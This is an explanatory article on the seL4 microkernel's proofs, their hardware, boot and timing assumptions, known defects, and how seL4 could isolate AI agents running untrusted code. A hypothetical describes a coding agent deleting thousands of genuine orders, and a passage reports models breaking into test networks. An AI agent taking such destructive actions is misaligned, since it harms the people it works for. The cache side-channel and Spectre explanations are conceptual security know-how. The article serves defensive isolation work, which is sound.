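All of these proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core. The 32-bit Arm column is the most complete, but it covers older chips. On the x86-64 processors in ordinary PCs and servers, seL4 has a proof of functional correctness but not of either isolation theorem.

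AArch64 is the only architecture on which the isolation theorems cover a kernel that also runs virtual machines. Supporting virtual machines made the proof harder, as Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The state of a virtual processor, like the numbers in a floating-point unit, sits in physical registers that can keep their contents when the kernel switches from one program to another. If the kernel left one virtual machine's registers in place, the next machine could read them. The earlier security proofs covered only objects in memory, so Proofcraft had to develop new techniques.

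### Time budgets and several cores

Neither isolation theorem guarantees that a thread will run on time, which matters in a car or a factory. With ordinary priorities, the highest-priority thread can occupy the processor indefinitely. The mixed-criticality systems (MCS) version of seL4 gives each thread a time budget. In an example from Heiser, a network driver may use 2 microseconds out of every 10, so it takes at most 20% of the processor even at the highest priority. A control loop that needs 20 milliseconds out of every 100 can then share the processor with the driver and still finish on time.

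Adding time budgets changed large parts of the kernel. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for this version, called MCS, on RISC-V in June 2026. Heiser had expected it in 2027. Some of the bugs fixed in the next release were found during this work. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to AArch64, but neither it nor the Foundation has reported an integrity or confidentiality proof for MCS on any processor. For now, a designer who wants the isolation theorems has to use priorities and fixed domains instead of time budgets.

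The lack of multicore verification is a bigger gap, since almost every computer has several cores. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) adds a footnote to the slogan that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel: "only when running on a single core". There is a version in which all cores share one kernel, but nobody has verified it. The theorems therefore apply to a four-core Raspberry Pi 5 only if three of its cores are left unused.

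Proofcraft is working around this by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The copies share no kernel data, so each one runs its system calls one after another, as the existing proof assumes. The verifiers must still show that no core interferes with another core's kernel memory. Programs on different cores communicate through shared pages. The start-up code has to give every copy its own share of the machine, which the current code cannot do properly on servers. The work covers arrangements that the designer fixes in advance. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

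Researchers at Riverside Research, a US non-profit, have an x86 prototype with a different design, in which a single kernel on one core handles system calls from programs on all the other cores. They have only a preliminary idea of how to verify it.

### When a system inherits a theorem

The Foundation publishes each verified configuration as a file of build settings. The proofs apply to a kernel built from one of these files, but not if the developer then turns on a second core or the debugging interface, even though most of the code is the same.

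The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 13 to 15 on x86-64 with support for 64-bit virtual machines turned on, a configuration no proof has ever covered. A malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together make the kernel jump to an address of their choice and run their own code in kernel mode. The release also fixed flaws that affected verified Arm configurations, in low-level operations whose correctness the proofs assume.

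Even with the right configuration, the theorems assume that the system's capabilities fit the policy. When seL4 starts, it gives the capabilities for all free memory to one initial program, which creates the other components and gives each its share. If a bug in that program gives the display write access to the shared page, the integrity theorem still holds, but only for a policy graph with an extra arrow for that access, so it no longer protects what the designer intended.

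To reduce this risk, the seL4 team developed capDL, a language in which a developer lists every object in the system and every capability to it. A standard initialiser reads the list at boot and builds the system from it. On 32-bit Arm, there is a proof that the resulting system conforms to the list. Proofcraft has started the same proof for AArch64, but until it is finished, users of that architecture have to trust the initialiser. On both architectures, somebody has to check that the list fits the policy and that the policy has arrows only where the designer wants them.

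## What the proof assumes about hardware, boot code and timing

A system with a verified configuration and correctly distributed capabilities can still leak or crash, because the theorems also depend on the processor, the devices around it and a small amount of unverified kernel code. In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. The check on the compiled binary has since removed the need to trust the compiler on processors where that check is available. The seL4 Foundation now publishes seven assumptions about the kernel and the machine, and two more about the logic and the proof checker.

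### Assembly code and saved registers

The kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly for Arm and a similar amount for other processors. Most of it runs when a program enters or leaves the kernel, and the rest operates the hardware directly. When the kernel switches between programs, it has to save and reload every register.

On Arm, seL4 failed to preserve a register called PAR_EL1 when it switched between virtual machines. An operating system inside a virtual machine can ask the processor to translate an address, and the processor puts the answer in PAR_EL1. According to the seL4 Foundation's notes for version 16.0.0, another virtual machine could overwrite the answer if it ran before the first one had read it. The fault had been in the 64-bit Arm kernel since 2018. It affected verified configurations because the proof assumes that the kernel switches registers correctly.

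The developers review this code by hand and test it heavily. Other research groups have proved assembly code correct, so the Foundation thinks this assumption could eventually be removed.

### Caches and address translation

A cache holds copies of recently used memory close to the processor, and the TLB (translation lookaside buffer) does the same for address translations. The proof assumes that neither affects the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel manages them properly. If the kernel takes a page of memory from a game and gives it to the file server but leaves the old translation in the TLB, the game can still read the page.

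Faults of this general kind have occurred. seL4 clears memory before reusing it, but on some Arm chips the zeros reached only a cache. The old contents stayed in main memory, where a program that bypassed the cache could still read them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed this and rated it hard to exploit, since a secure system should not reuse memory across a security boundary.

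A worse bug remained until July 2026 in every version for 32-bit Armv7 processors that ran without virtual machine support, including the verified ones. A program could make its capability for a page out of date by mapping the page and then mapping and removing a page table. If it then asked the kernel to clean the cache for that page, the kernel used an address that was no longer mapped, and the whole system crashed. Any program with a supply of free memory could create the capabilities it needed for this, but the standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give ordinary components such a supply.

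The crash is related to another assumption on the list, which concerns virtual memory. The kernel's own memory accesses also go through page tables, so a wrong entry could change which memory the kernel's variables occupy. The team proved a set of conditions that prevent this. Isabelle checked those proofs but could not check that the set was complete, so the Foundation asks readers to trust the team's judgement that it is. The Foundation adds that most verification projects would not count this as an assumption.

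### Boot code and the physical machine

About 1,200 lines of seL4 run once, when the machine starts. This code measures the machine's memory, sets up the kernel's data and creates the first capabilities. A mistake here could give the first program a capability for memory that the kernel occupies, and the starting state that every later proof assumes would then be wrong. No user program has run at this point, so an attacker would have to work through the firmware or the kernel image. Bad information from the firmware is a plausible source of trouble, and version 16.0.0 added checks on some of the tables that the kernel reads from a PC's firmware.

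The seL4 team once proved the boot code of an earlier version correct, down to the executable specification, but the current code has no such proof. At the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality proposed moving the decisions about memory and capabilities into a separate program that runs before the kernel. The kernel would receive a map of its resources, and its required starting state would be easier to specify.

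The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as the formal model predicts. A Rowhammer attack can break this assumption by reading the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If one of those bits is in a page table, the attacking program may gain access to the kernel's memory without making a system call. Heiser also mentions radiation and overclocking, and writes that in such cases "all bets are off". Error-correcting memory makes flipped bits rarer. Engineers can also prove that a processor's design follows its instruction set, but this doesn't protect a chip from damage or manufacturing faults.

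The model can also be wrong about hardware that works perfectly. It assumes that reading memory returns what the kernel last wrote there, but a device's control registers often return something else. CSIRO's *Introducing Device Untyped Memory in seL4* explains that the program configuring a system could once present device registers to the kernel as ordinary memory, which could crash the kernel. The developers trusted that program, but they felt that a verified kernel should not crash regardless, so they changed the kernel to keep device registers separate from ordinary memory.

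### Devices that bypass the processor

Many devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read or write memory without going through the processor. To receive a packet, a driver gives the network card a physical address, and the card writes the packet there. Page tables and capabilities restrict programs but not the card. An attacker who controls the driver can therefore give the card an address inside the kernel, then send the machine a packet that overwrites kernel memory with data the attacker chose. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or access only the memory they are supposed to. A developer on the seL4 mailing list explained in 2015 that the kernel cannot in general enforce this, so the designer of each system has to check it.

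The assumption about DMA matters most to an ordinary user, because nearly every fast device uses DMA, and drivers make up 70% of the Linux kernel's code according to Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers*. A small controller may not need DMA. Most other systems use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks the addresses a device uses, as page tables check a program's. With an IOMMU, Heiser's group can run an unmodified Linux driver inside its own virtual machine, and a compromised driver can make the device write only to memory the designer has set aside for it. The designer then has to trust the IOMMU and its configuration, and the group is still working on a clean model of IOMMUs for seL4. The same problem arises on a larger scale with graphics processors that a guest controls directly.

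Without an IOMMU, a driver that uses DMA has to be correct, and the Foundation says that someone must verify it for the kernel's proof to apply. The security company Galois has done this for one Ethernet driver written in C, together with a model of the device based on the manufacturer's datasheet. Datasheets contain errors, so the model can be wrong. Even a driver without DMA can halt the machine on some processors by writing to a read-only device register.

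### How a shared cache leaks a secret

The last assumption, which applies only to the confidentiality theorem, is that the formal model includes every way information can flow. The Foundation states that this is false. The model does not represent time, so it omits timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take.

Take a very small cache with eight slots, where block n of memory can only go into the slot whose number is the remainder of n divided by 8. In the car computer, the brake controller looks up a setting in a table with one block for each 20 km/h of speed. Entry k of the table goes into slot k. At 50 km/h the controller reads entry 2, and at 120 km/h it reads entry 6. An attacker who has captured the music player can find out which:

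1. The player reads eight blocks of its own, which fill all eight slots.
2. The player's time slice ends. The controller runs and reads entry 6, which pushes the player's block out of slot 6.
3. The player reads its eight blocks again and times each one. Seven take about 4 processor cycles. The block in slot 6 takes 200, because it has to come from main memory.

The player now knows, through a technique called prime-and-probe, that the car is doing between 120 and 139 km/h. Everything the kernel stored for the player is the same as it would have been at 50 km/h, so the theorem still holds. Real programs touch many other blocks, which makes the signal noisy, but an attacker can repeat the measurement. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018), the original paper on protecting seL4 against such leaks, cites attacks that extracted encryption keys from a program on another core through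 a cache that the cores share.

These attacks use a side channel, because the victim leaks the secret by accident. In a covert channel, a malicious program with access to the secret sends it on purpose. Using the eight slots, it could send three bits per turn. At one turn every 10 milliseconds, the cycle of the car's schedule, sending a 256-bit key would take 86 turns, or less than a second.

### Spectre and Meltdown

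Covert channels used to seem less serious because they need code inside the victim to send the data. The Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, showed that attackers could make ordinary code do this. Rather than wait for a slow result, such as whether an index is within the bounds of an array, a processor guesses it and keeps executing. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but the blocks it loaded stay in the cache.

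An attacker gives a function many valid indexes, which trains the processor to predict that the next one will also be within bounds, and then gives it an index far outside the array. Before the bounds check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte at that index and uses it to choose which block of memory to load next. The processor discards these results when the check fails, but the block stays in the cache, and the attacker can identify it by timing memory reads. The bounds check is correct, so someone could prove the function correct even though it leaks the byte.

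Meltdown, published at the same time, was a hardware flaw. On many Intel processors, a user program could speculatively read kernel memory before the processor enforced the page table's ban, then recover the value from the cache. Kernels had relied on that ban to protect their own memory, which they kept in every program's address space. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) came out that April with defences against both attacks on x86. While a program runs on a vulnerable processor, only the small part of the kernel needed for kernel entry stays in the program's address space.

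### Time protection

Ge and colleagues argued that operating systems should protect against timing leaks just as they protect memory, and called this time protection. An operating system can prevent leaks through hardware that programs share, by dividing each piece of that hardware between domains or resetting it whenever the kernel switches domains. It cannot help a program whose own running time depends on a secret, such as a password check that stops at the first wrong letter.

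Page colouring can divide the large caches outside the core. A page's position in memory determines which part of such a cache it can occupy, and that part is called its colour. A cache of size S, with w places for each address and pages of size P, has S/(wP) colours. A 1 MB cache with 16 places and 4 KB pages has 16 colours, so a kernel can give the controller pages of four colours and the player pages of four others, and the two never compete for space in that cache. A typical 32 KB first-level cache with eight places has 32/(8 × 4) = 1 colour, so page colouring cannot divide it.

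The kernel therefore has to flush the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictor, which stores the processor's guesses. In the eight-slot example, the player would come back to an empty cache, and all eight reads would be slow at any speed. But the time a flush takes can also leak information, because the cache must first write changed data back to memory, which takes longer when there is more of it. So the kernel always waits as long as the longest possible flush would take.

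The kernel's own code can also leak information, because one domain's system calls leave traces in the cache that another domain can detect. Ge and colleagues added an operation that copies the kernel, so that each domain has its own code, stack and nearly all the data, in its own cache colours. The kernel has to access the small amount of data that is still shared in the same way every time. It also blocks or divides up device interrupts, because a program could use their timing to send a few bits to the next domain.

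Ge and colleagues tested this on Arm and x86 processors and found the overhead low and the protection largely effective. Some leaks remained because the branch predictors and the prefetchers, which load data before a program needs it, kept some state that no instruction could reset. Researchers at ETH Zürich later added such an instruction, called `fence.t`, to an open-source RISC-V processor. It adds 0.4% to the silicon area and takes no longer than flushing the first-level data cache, which the kernel has to do anyway. It closed every timing channel they knew of on that processor.

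The design covers one core at a time. Programs running simultaneously on different cores can still signal to each other by varying how heavily they use the path to memory. Ge and colleagues thought this was probably impossible to prevent on the hardware of the time. They also required that programs from different domains never share a core through hyperthreading.

### How far the proof has come

Tests can show that known leaks are gone, but only a proof could rule out the others. Such a proof is difficult because the instruction set specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. Manufacturers leave timing unspecified so that they can change their caches and predictors without breaking existing software. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof would be possible for hardware that met an additional contract, roughly that every hidden part of the processor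 that affects timing can be divided between domains or reset, and that the reset can take a fixed time. According to Sison, the proof relies entirely on this contract, so the theorem would not apply to a chip that violates it. *Granite* (2026) offers a method for proving related timing contracts about a processor's design.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, built the theory that connects the contract to seL4. The existing confidentiality proof compares two runs step by step, but here nobody knows the exact steps because processors reorder memory accesses in ways their makers do not publish. They therefore replaced the sequence of accesses with a set of all the addresses a domain might touch, erring on the side of too many. If the kernel reads one field of an object, for instance, the set contains the whole object. They proved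 that if this set always stays within the domain's own share of memory, and the hardware satisfies the contract, one domain cannot affect another's timing. Because the order of accesses no longer matters, the result should carry over from the specification to the C code.

The remaining task is to prove that seL4 keeps the set within bounds. In July 2026, Sison reported that the proof for the abstract specification was in progress on RISC-V, and that proofs for the executable specification and the C code were still to come. Early attempts had broken many of seL4's existing proofs, but by September a change of approach had removed the main cause, according to *Where are we with time protection?* (Sison, 2026).

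This first proof will cover only domains that do not communicate, so it would not apply to the car, where the controller passes its speed to the display through a shared page. Copying data between separate pages would close the timing leak through that page, but it is slow. Reserving colours for shared pages wastes space. The group is now using an experimental RISC-V platform that can flush one domain's part of the shared cache at a time. Proofs about one-way communication will come after that.

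### The defects found since 2009

The verified code's clean functional record extends to integrity, where the Foundation reports no defect since that proof was finished. The release notes for versions 13, 14 and 16 list seven defects as relevant to security:

| Defect | Rating | Versions | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer crash with virtual machines on several cores | Critical | 12.0 to 12.1 | Unverified configuration |
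| Crash when clearing cached data for a read-only page (AArch64) | Critical | 5.0 to 12.1 | Unverified configuration |
| Cleared memory still readable outside the cache (Arm) | Medium | 4.0 to 12.1 | Cache management |
| Wrong records for virtual processors, leading to a crash (x86) | Critical | 4.0 to 13.0 | Unverified configuration |
| Escape from a virtual machine into the kernel (x86-64) | Critical | 13.0 to 15.0 | Unverified configuration |
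| Crash when cleaning the cache for an unmapped page (Armv7) | Critical | All before 16.0 | Cache management, including verified configurations |
| PAR_EL1 register not saved (Arm) | Medium | 9.0 to 15.0 on AArch64 | Register switching, including verified configurations |

The Armv7 crash is the hardest to classify. The Foundation counts it as a failed assumption, because the proof assumes cache operations are harmless. But the kernel crashed because it did not check whether the page was still mapped, and people expect the proof to cover how the kernel checks a program's requests. The Foundation's page on the proofs says that every class of unverified code has had "small defects", which understates this one.

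A proof can also hold when the specification is wrong. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a case on Arm where the program managing a virtual machine changed its timer registers and the kernel sometimes restored the old values. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft found this while proving integrity for AArch64, after functional correctness had been proved, so the specification probably had the same fault as the code. Sison also points out that the theorems do not yet quite match what a programmer would expect from seL4's manual, which makes it hard to prove properties of programs that use the kernel.

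The Foundation answers worries about its list by saying that "assumptions are not limitations or problems". An exhaustive list lets an auditor concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. This is largely fair. Linux also needs working hardware, correct boot code and well-behaved devices, and its millions of lines of code must be right too. Heiser counts about 10 critical exploits a year for Linux, although it does far more than seL4 and far more people attack it. The list has also been useful in practice. Version 16 concentrated on testing the assumptions, and version 17 on auditing the unproved code in verified configurations, where many of this year's problems were.

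Some of these assumptions are easier to audit than others. One person can read 340 lines of assembly, but nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect a commercial processor. The Foundation believes that further proofs could in theory remove the assumptions about the kernel's own code, and that the hard part is combining those proofs in a single framework. Some assumption about the physical machine will always remain. Unlike the others, the assumption about information flow is known to be false on today's ordinary processors, so a designer who needs to keep secrets there has to measure the leaks on the actual chip.

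## Why a fixed embedded system is easier to protect than a machine running AI agents

Nearly every team that has deployed seL4 knew beforehand which programs its machine would run and which of them had to communicate. The isolation theorems depend on a policy that somebody has to write, and that policy can be short when the system has few parts and they never change. A machine running AI agents executes programs that nobody chose in advance. seL4 can protect such a machine too, but its theorems cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

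### Helicopters, cars and voice systems

The best-known trial was part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The engineers started with a modified commercial quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA also paid a group of attackers, the Red Team, to break into both. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (Aviation Today, 2017) describes how the Red Team took over a drone. They used Wi-Fi to get into the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera, then reached the drone's encryption keys through a flaw in memory protection. They overwrote the keys, disrupted the video and replaced the ground station with their own.

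The engineers then separated the camera from everything that mattered for flight. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes how they did this on the Little Bird, whose mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One held all the security-critical code, including the code for communicating with the ground station and the flight-control computer. The other held Linux and the camera software, and the Red Team installed its own code there. In February 2017 the helicopter flew around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while that code and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely. DARPA reports that the Red Team could take over the aircraft remotely when the programme began, and that two test pilots were on board for the final attack.

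Civilian products now use seL4 too. NIO has used it in its cars since the ONVO L60 of 2024. The Dutch company MEP built it into a voice system that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Collins Aerospace ran its unmodified drone mission software in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated mission with several drones. At the foundation's 2026 summit, Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses presented a system that lets people use a screen across the boundary between a sensitive network and another network. A small broker program is the only software with access to both networks.

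seL4's proof suits fixed embedded systems because their designers can write the policy once. In HACMS, the engineers modeled the components and their connections, then built the software automatically from that model. Cofer and colleagues (2018) describe seL4 as guaranteeing the separation specified in the model. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, also fixes how the components share memory and network bandwidth, since a card terminal or a car rarely changes function.

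The critical parts can also be small. For one Ethernet controller, the LionsOS driver has 569 lines and the Linux driver has 4,775. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines, so people can realistically verify them one by one. Old software that nobody wants to rewrite runs in a virtual machine.

seL4 is still hard to use. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and admits that most successful deployments so far have needed either close help from its creators or several graduates of his university.

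### What an agent needs from a computer

In an agent workload, a language model runs commands, writes and executes code and uses tools on a computer with little step-by-step human direction. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a bug that sometimes makes an online shop charge customers twice. The model runs in a remote data centre and sends commands to a program on the work machine, which executes them and returns the output.

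The agent copies the shop's source code and installs several hundred packages from a public registry, some of which run scripts during installation. It starts a database and a web server, opens the shop in a browser, clicks the payment button twice and finds two charges. It then edits the code, runs the tests on 16 processor cores, and uploads the fix to a separate branch for the developer to review.

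In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) count model-written shell commands, scripts fetched at run time and plugins of unknown origin among the untrusted code that agents run on developers' machines. Nobody could draw a useful policy graph for all these programs beforehand, because the agent chooses them as it goes and most of them have to read and write the same files. Geiger (2026) points out in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* that a coding agent needs to run commands, change files and use the network, which is also what an attacker does after taking over a program.

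The danger may come from a malicious package, instructions planted in a web page, or the model itself. The integrity theorem applies equally to all three because it assumes nothing about how the code in a component behaves.

### The same job in three arrangements

The table compares three ways the developer could run this job: a Linux container, a virtual machine on KVM (the hypervisor built into Linux) and a Linux guest on seL4. All three also depend on the processor and its firmware.

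| | Linux container | Virtual machine on KVM | Linux guest on seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | The host's Linux kernel and the container software | The host's Linux kernel, including KVM, and the program that imitates the guest's devices | seL4's unproved code, the initialiser, the network gateway and the IOMMU set-up |
| Size | About 40 million lines of source, of which one machine uses a part | The same kernel, plus about 50,000 lines (Firecracker) to over a million (QEMU) | About 1,500 unproved lines in a kernel of about 10,000, plus the components outside it |
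| What a Linux kernel bug can give the agent | The whole machine | The guest, until the agent finds another bug in the host's software | The guest, until the agent finds a bug in the trusted code or the hardware |
| Theorem | None | None | Integrity and confidentiality on one core of a 64-bit Arm processor; none for guests on x86-64 |

In a container, the Linux kernel gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other programs, but those programs still make system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. If one of the shop's packages exploits a bug in that kernel, it can read the files of every other container. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand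 vulnerabilities in a single month. Most of these would not let an attacker out of a container, but a single one that did would be enough.

A virtual machine gives the agent its own Linux kernel, so the same bug leaves the attacker inside the guest. To get out, the attacker needs another bug, either in KVM or in the program that emulates the guest's disk and network card. This is a much narrower target, which is why cloud companies use virtual machines to separate their customers. Kata Containers, an open-source project, puts each container inside a small virtual machine. One of its founders, Xu Wang, told Superuser that agents need this isolation because nobody can vouch for code a model has written. Agents that only summarise text may not need a virtual machine.

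The third arrangement also puts the agent in a Linux guest, but with seL4 underneath. Each guest has a monitor, an ordinary program that imitates the machine's devices for that guest alone. An attacker who captures the monitor gains only the capabilities it holds, which are for the memory and connections of the same guest. The designer can therefore put the guest and its monitor under one label, and the monitor is not part of what the other guests have to trust. With a second agent on the machine, the policy looks like this:

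```
Guest A <---> Gateway <---> Guest B
                 |
           Network driver
```

This graph has four labels and stays the same whatever the agents install. The integrity theorem shows that nothing running in guest A can change guest B's memory, even if it has taken over A's Linux kernel. The confidentiality theorem shows that information from A can reach B only through the gateway, apart from timing channels. Both theorems treat each guest as one component, so they do not protect the shop's database from a malicious package in the same guest.

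Security then depends heavily on the gateway, which decides what each guest may send to the network. A gateway that only filters packets can be small. Robbie VanVossen of the engineering company DornerWorks wrote a firewall in the programming language Rust that runs on seL4 between an Ethernet driver and a virtual machine, and verified it with an automatic tool. A gateway that must decrypt connections and inspect the requests inside also needs a cryptographic library, which is many times larger than a packet filter.

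The table also lists no theorem for guests on x86-64, though most servers outside the largest cloud companies use these processors, according to Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025). The flaw fixed this year, which let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run code inside seL4 itself, was in that configuration. Someone who runs agents on an x86 server with seL4 today gets a small kernel, but no proof that it keeps the guests apart.

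### Graphics processors

The agent that fixes the shop does not need a graphics processor (GPU), because the model runs elsewhere. An agent that trains models needs one, and so does a company that runs the model on its own machine.

The simplest way to give a guest a GPU is passthrough. The monitor maps the GPU's control registers into the guest's memory, and the manufacturer's driver, running inside the guest, writes commands to them. The commands specify which memory the GPU reads and writes by DMA. As with a network card, only the IOMMU then prevents a compromised driver from using the device to access other guests' memory, and seL4's proof does not cover the IOMMU.

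When the agent finishes, the GPU goes to another guest. The GPU has many gigabytes of its own memory, which may still contain the first customer's data or model. seL4 does not manage that memory, so something else has to clear it. The GPU's firmware also has to be correct.

Sharing one GPU between several guests makes isolation depend even more on the device. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into as many as seven parts. Introl's *Multi-tenant GPU security*, a guide from a company that installs such hardware, describes this as real hardware separation, but warns that programs sharing a GPU can leak information to each other through competition for its resources. Many network cards can also appear as several separate cards, one per guest, and the card itself then has to keep the guests' traffic apart. Neutrality, which is building a server hypervisor called Atoll on seL4, made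 this point about trusting devices to the seL4 community in a slide titled "seL4 is not the (only) root of trust".

A designer can avoid some of this by running the agent's commands away from the GPU. Red Hat describes platforms that run an agent's commands in disposable sandboxes, separate from its reasoning. On seL4, one guest could hold the GPU, its driver and the model, while another held the shell and the shop's code, with only text passing between them. An attacker in the second guest could not write to the GPU's registers. This does not help an agent whose job is to write GPU code.

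### Many cores and changing workloads

The isolation theorems cover only a single core. The shop's tests take 2 minutes on 16 cores and would take up to 32 minutes on one. Proofcraft's plan for several cores, with a separate copy of seL4 on each, runs until 2028. It also raises a problem with devices on servers, because each copy has its own page tables but the IOMMU serves the whole machine, so the copies have to share part of its tables.

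The unverified version with one kernel for all cores is available now. It uses a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time, and Guangtao Zhu of UNSW found that this can make critical kernel operations take about 50% longer. The effect on the shop's tests would be much smaller, because programs in a guest make most of their system calls to the guest's own Linux kernel. In a keynote in October 2025, Heiser recommended running Linux without privileges on seL4 and said that the overhead of a well-tuned microkernel is "in the noise". He advocates for seL4, though, and a machine full of agents compiling code is a harder test than the devices seL4 mostly runs on.

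The fixed schedule that the confidentiality theorem requires is especially wasteful for agents, which spend much of their time waiting for the model's next command. If ten agents share a core and each waits 80% of the time, the fixed schedule leaves the core idle about 80% of the time. An operator who needs only integrity can avoid this waste by using ordinary priorities.

Agent platforms also create and delete sandboxes all day, whereas most frameworks for seL4 fix the set of components when the system is built. This may matter less than it seems, because typical cloud virtual machines already have a fixed amount of memory and their own processor cores (Zhou and colleagues, 2023). An operator could therefore set up 20 guests of equal size in advance and restart each one from a clean image after every job. For workloads that vary more, Zhu is building Carrels, a prototype on LionsOS that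 creates, removes and moves small services while the system runs. He reports low overhead in early tests.

### Harm within the rules

Suppose the developer gives the agent the password to the shop's real database so it can look at the duplicate charges. The agent decides the duplicates are the bug and deletes them, along with several thousand genuine orders. Every message went from the guest through the gateway to the database, as the policy allows, so the kernel worked correctly and no theorem was broken. The theorems would also hold if the agent uploaded a fix with a security hole in it and the developer approved it.

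Problems of this kind may be more common than attacks on kernels. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations this summer. In most cases they got in through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A proven kernel would not prevent the use of an exposed key that works from anywhere on the internet.

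Red Hat's design keeps credentials out of the sandbox and adds them to requests at the network boundary, so the agent can use a key without holding it. On seL4, the gateway could do this. But a gateway that adds the key to any request lets the agent do everything the key allows. So the gateway has to check each request and, for example, allow only code uploads to the branch the agent is working on.

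A confused deputy is a program that others can trick into misusing its authority. Heiser argues that capabilities prevent this, because a program has to present a capability for the particular object it wants. That is true of seL4's own objects, but the key to a code-hosting service is an ordinary string of characters that the service will accept from anyone, so the gateway's rules have to limit each request to particular objects.

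*The Ideal OS For AI Is A Message-Passing Microkernel* (2026), published by Foundation, a company that sells secure devices, argues that today's operating systems are designed as if a human is acting and software is only a tool. It proposes a microkernel with explicit policies for agents. This would at least make the permissions visible, but somebody would still have to decide what each agent needs for each job, whereas the designers of the Little Bird had to do so only once. If the rules are too strict for an agent to finish its job, developers tend to loosen them.

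### Why a boundary without bugs is worth more now

Nevertheless, seL4 is good at separating guests and guarding a narrow channel between them, and doing so without bugs has become more valuable. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not deliberately left a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

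Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also notes that nobody was defending the network, that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is only indirect evidence about virtual machines, because a company network is a different target from a hypervisor.

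Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

The difficulty of finding bugs has always protected ordinary software. If a hypervisor has 20 exploitable bugs and an expert needs six months to find one, few attackers will bother. If a model can find one for a few hundred dollars, many will, and fixing that bug leaves 19. An attacker will not find a buffer overflow in the proven part of seL4, however long they search, and has to turn instead to the gateway, the firmware or the IOMMU set-up, which ordinary servers also have.

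Defenders can use the same models, and the large number of Linux patches suggests that they are doing so. Ordinary kernels may therefore improve quickly, which would narrow seL4's advantage. But developers keep adding code to Linux, and the number of bugs fixed doesn't show how many remain.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that people should build powerful AI that provably meets human-written requirements. Hardware would run only software that came with a proof of compliance, and would stop working if someone tampered with the hardware. They expected AI to write most of the proofs and a simple program to check them, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote them.

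*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the shop, the specification might be that no genuine order ever disappears, and the world model would have to cover the database, the payment company and what counts as a genuine order.

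Andrew Dickson made the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about a model of the world, and nobody has a model good enough to prove much about the most feared dangers, such as new diseases or the manipulation of whole societies. Even where the model is good, someone has to keep checking that the machine still matches it, perhaps by inspecting a rival's hardware. AI that writes proofs faster does not solve either problem.

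These objections are strong against a guarantee that an AI will do no harm in the world, but much weaker against a guarantee that code in one guest cannot write to another guest's memory. The second guarantee is about a machine that people designed, and seL4's integrity theorem already proves most of it for one core. Extending that guarantee to a whole server, with its GPUs, firmware and many cores, requires proving much more code and hardware correct.

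## What it cost people to verify seL4 and later kernels

The effort a proof takes limits how much more of a computer people can protect, and for many years the best evidence about that effort came from seL4. The team recorded how long each part of the work took, how many lines of proof it produced, and what happened when someone changed the kernel afterwards.

### Where the person-years went

A person-year is the work one person does in a year. In 2014 Klein and colleagues listed the effort behind the kernel and its proofs:

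| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, documentation and Haskell prototype | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
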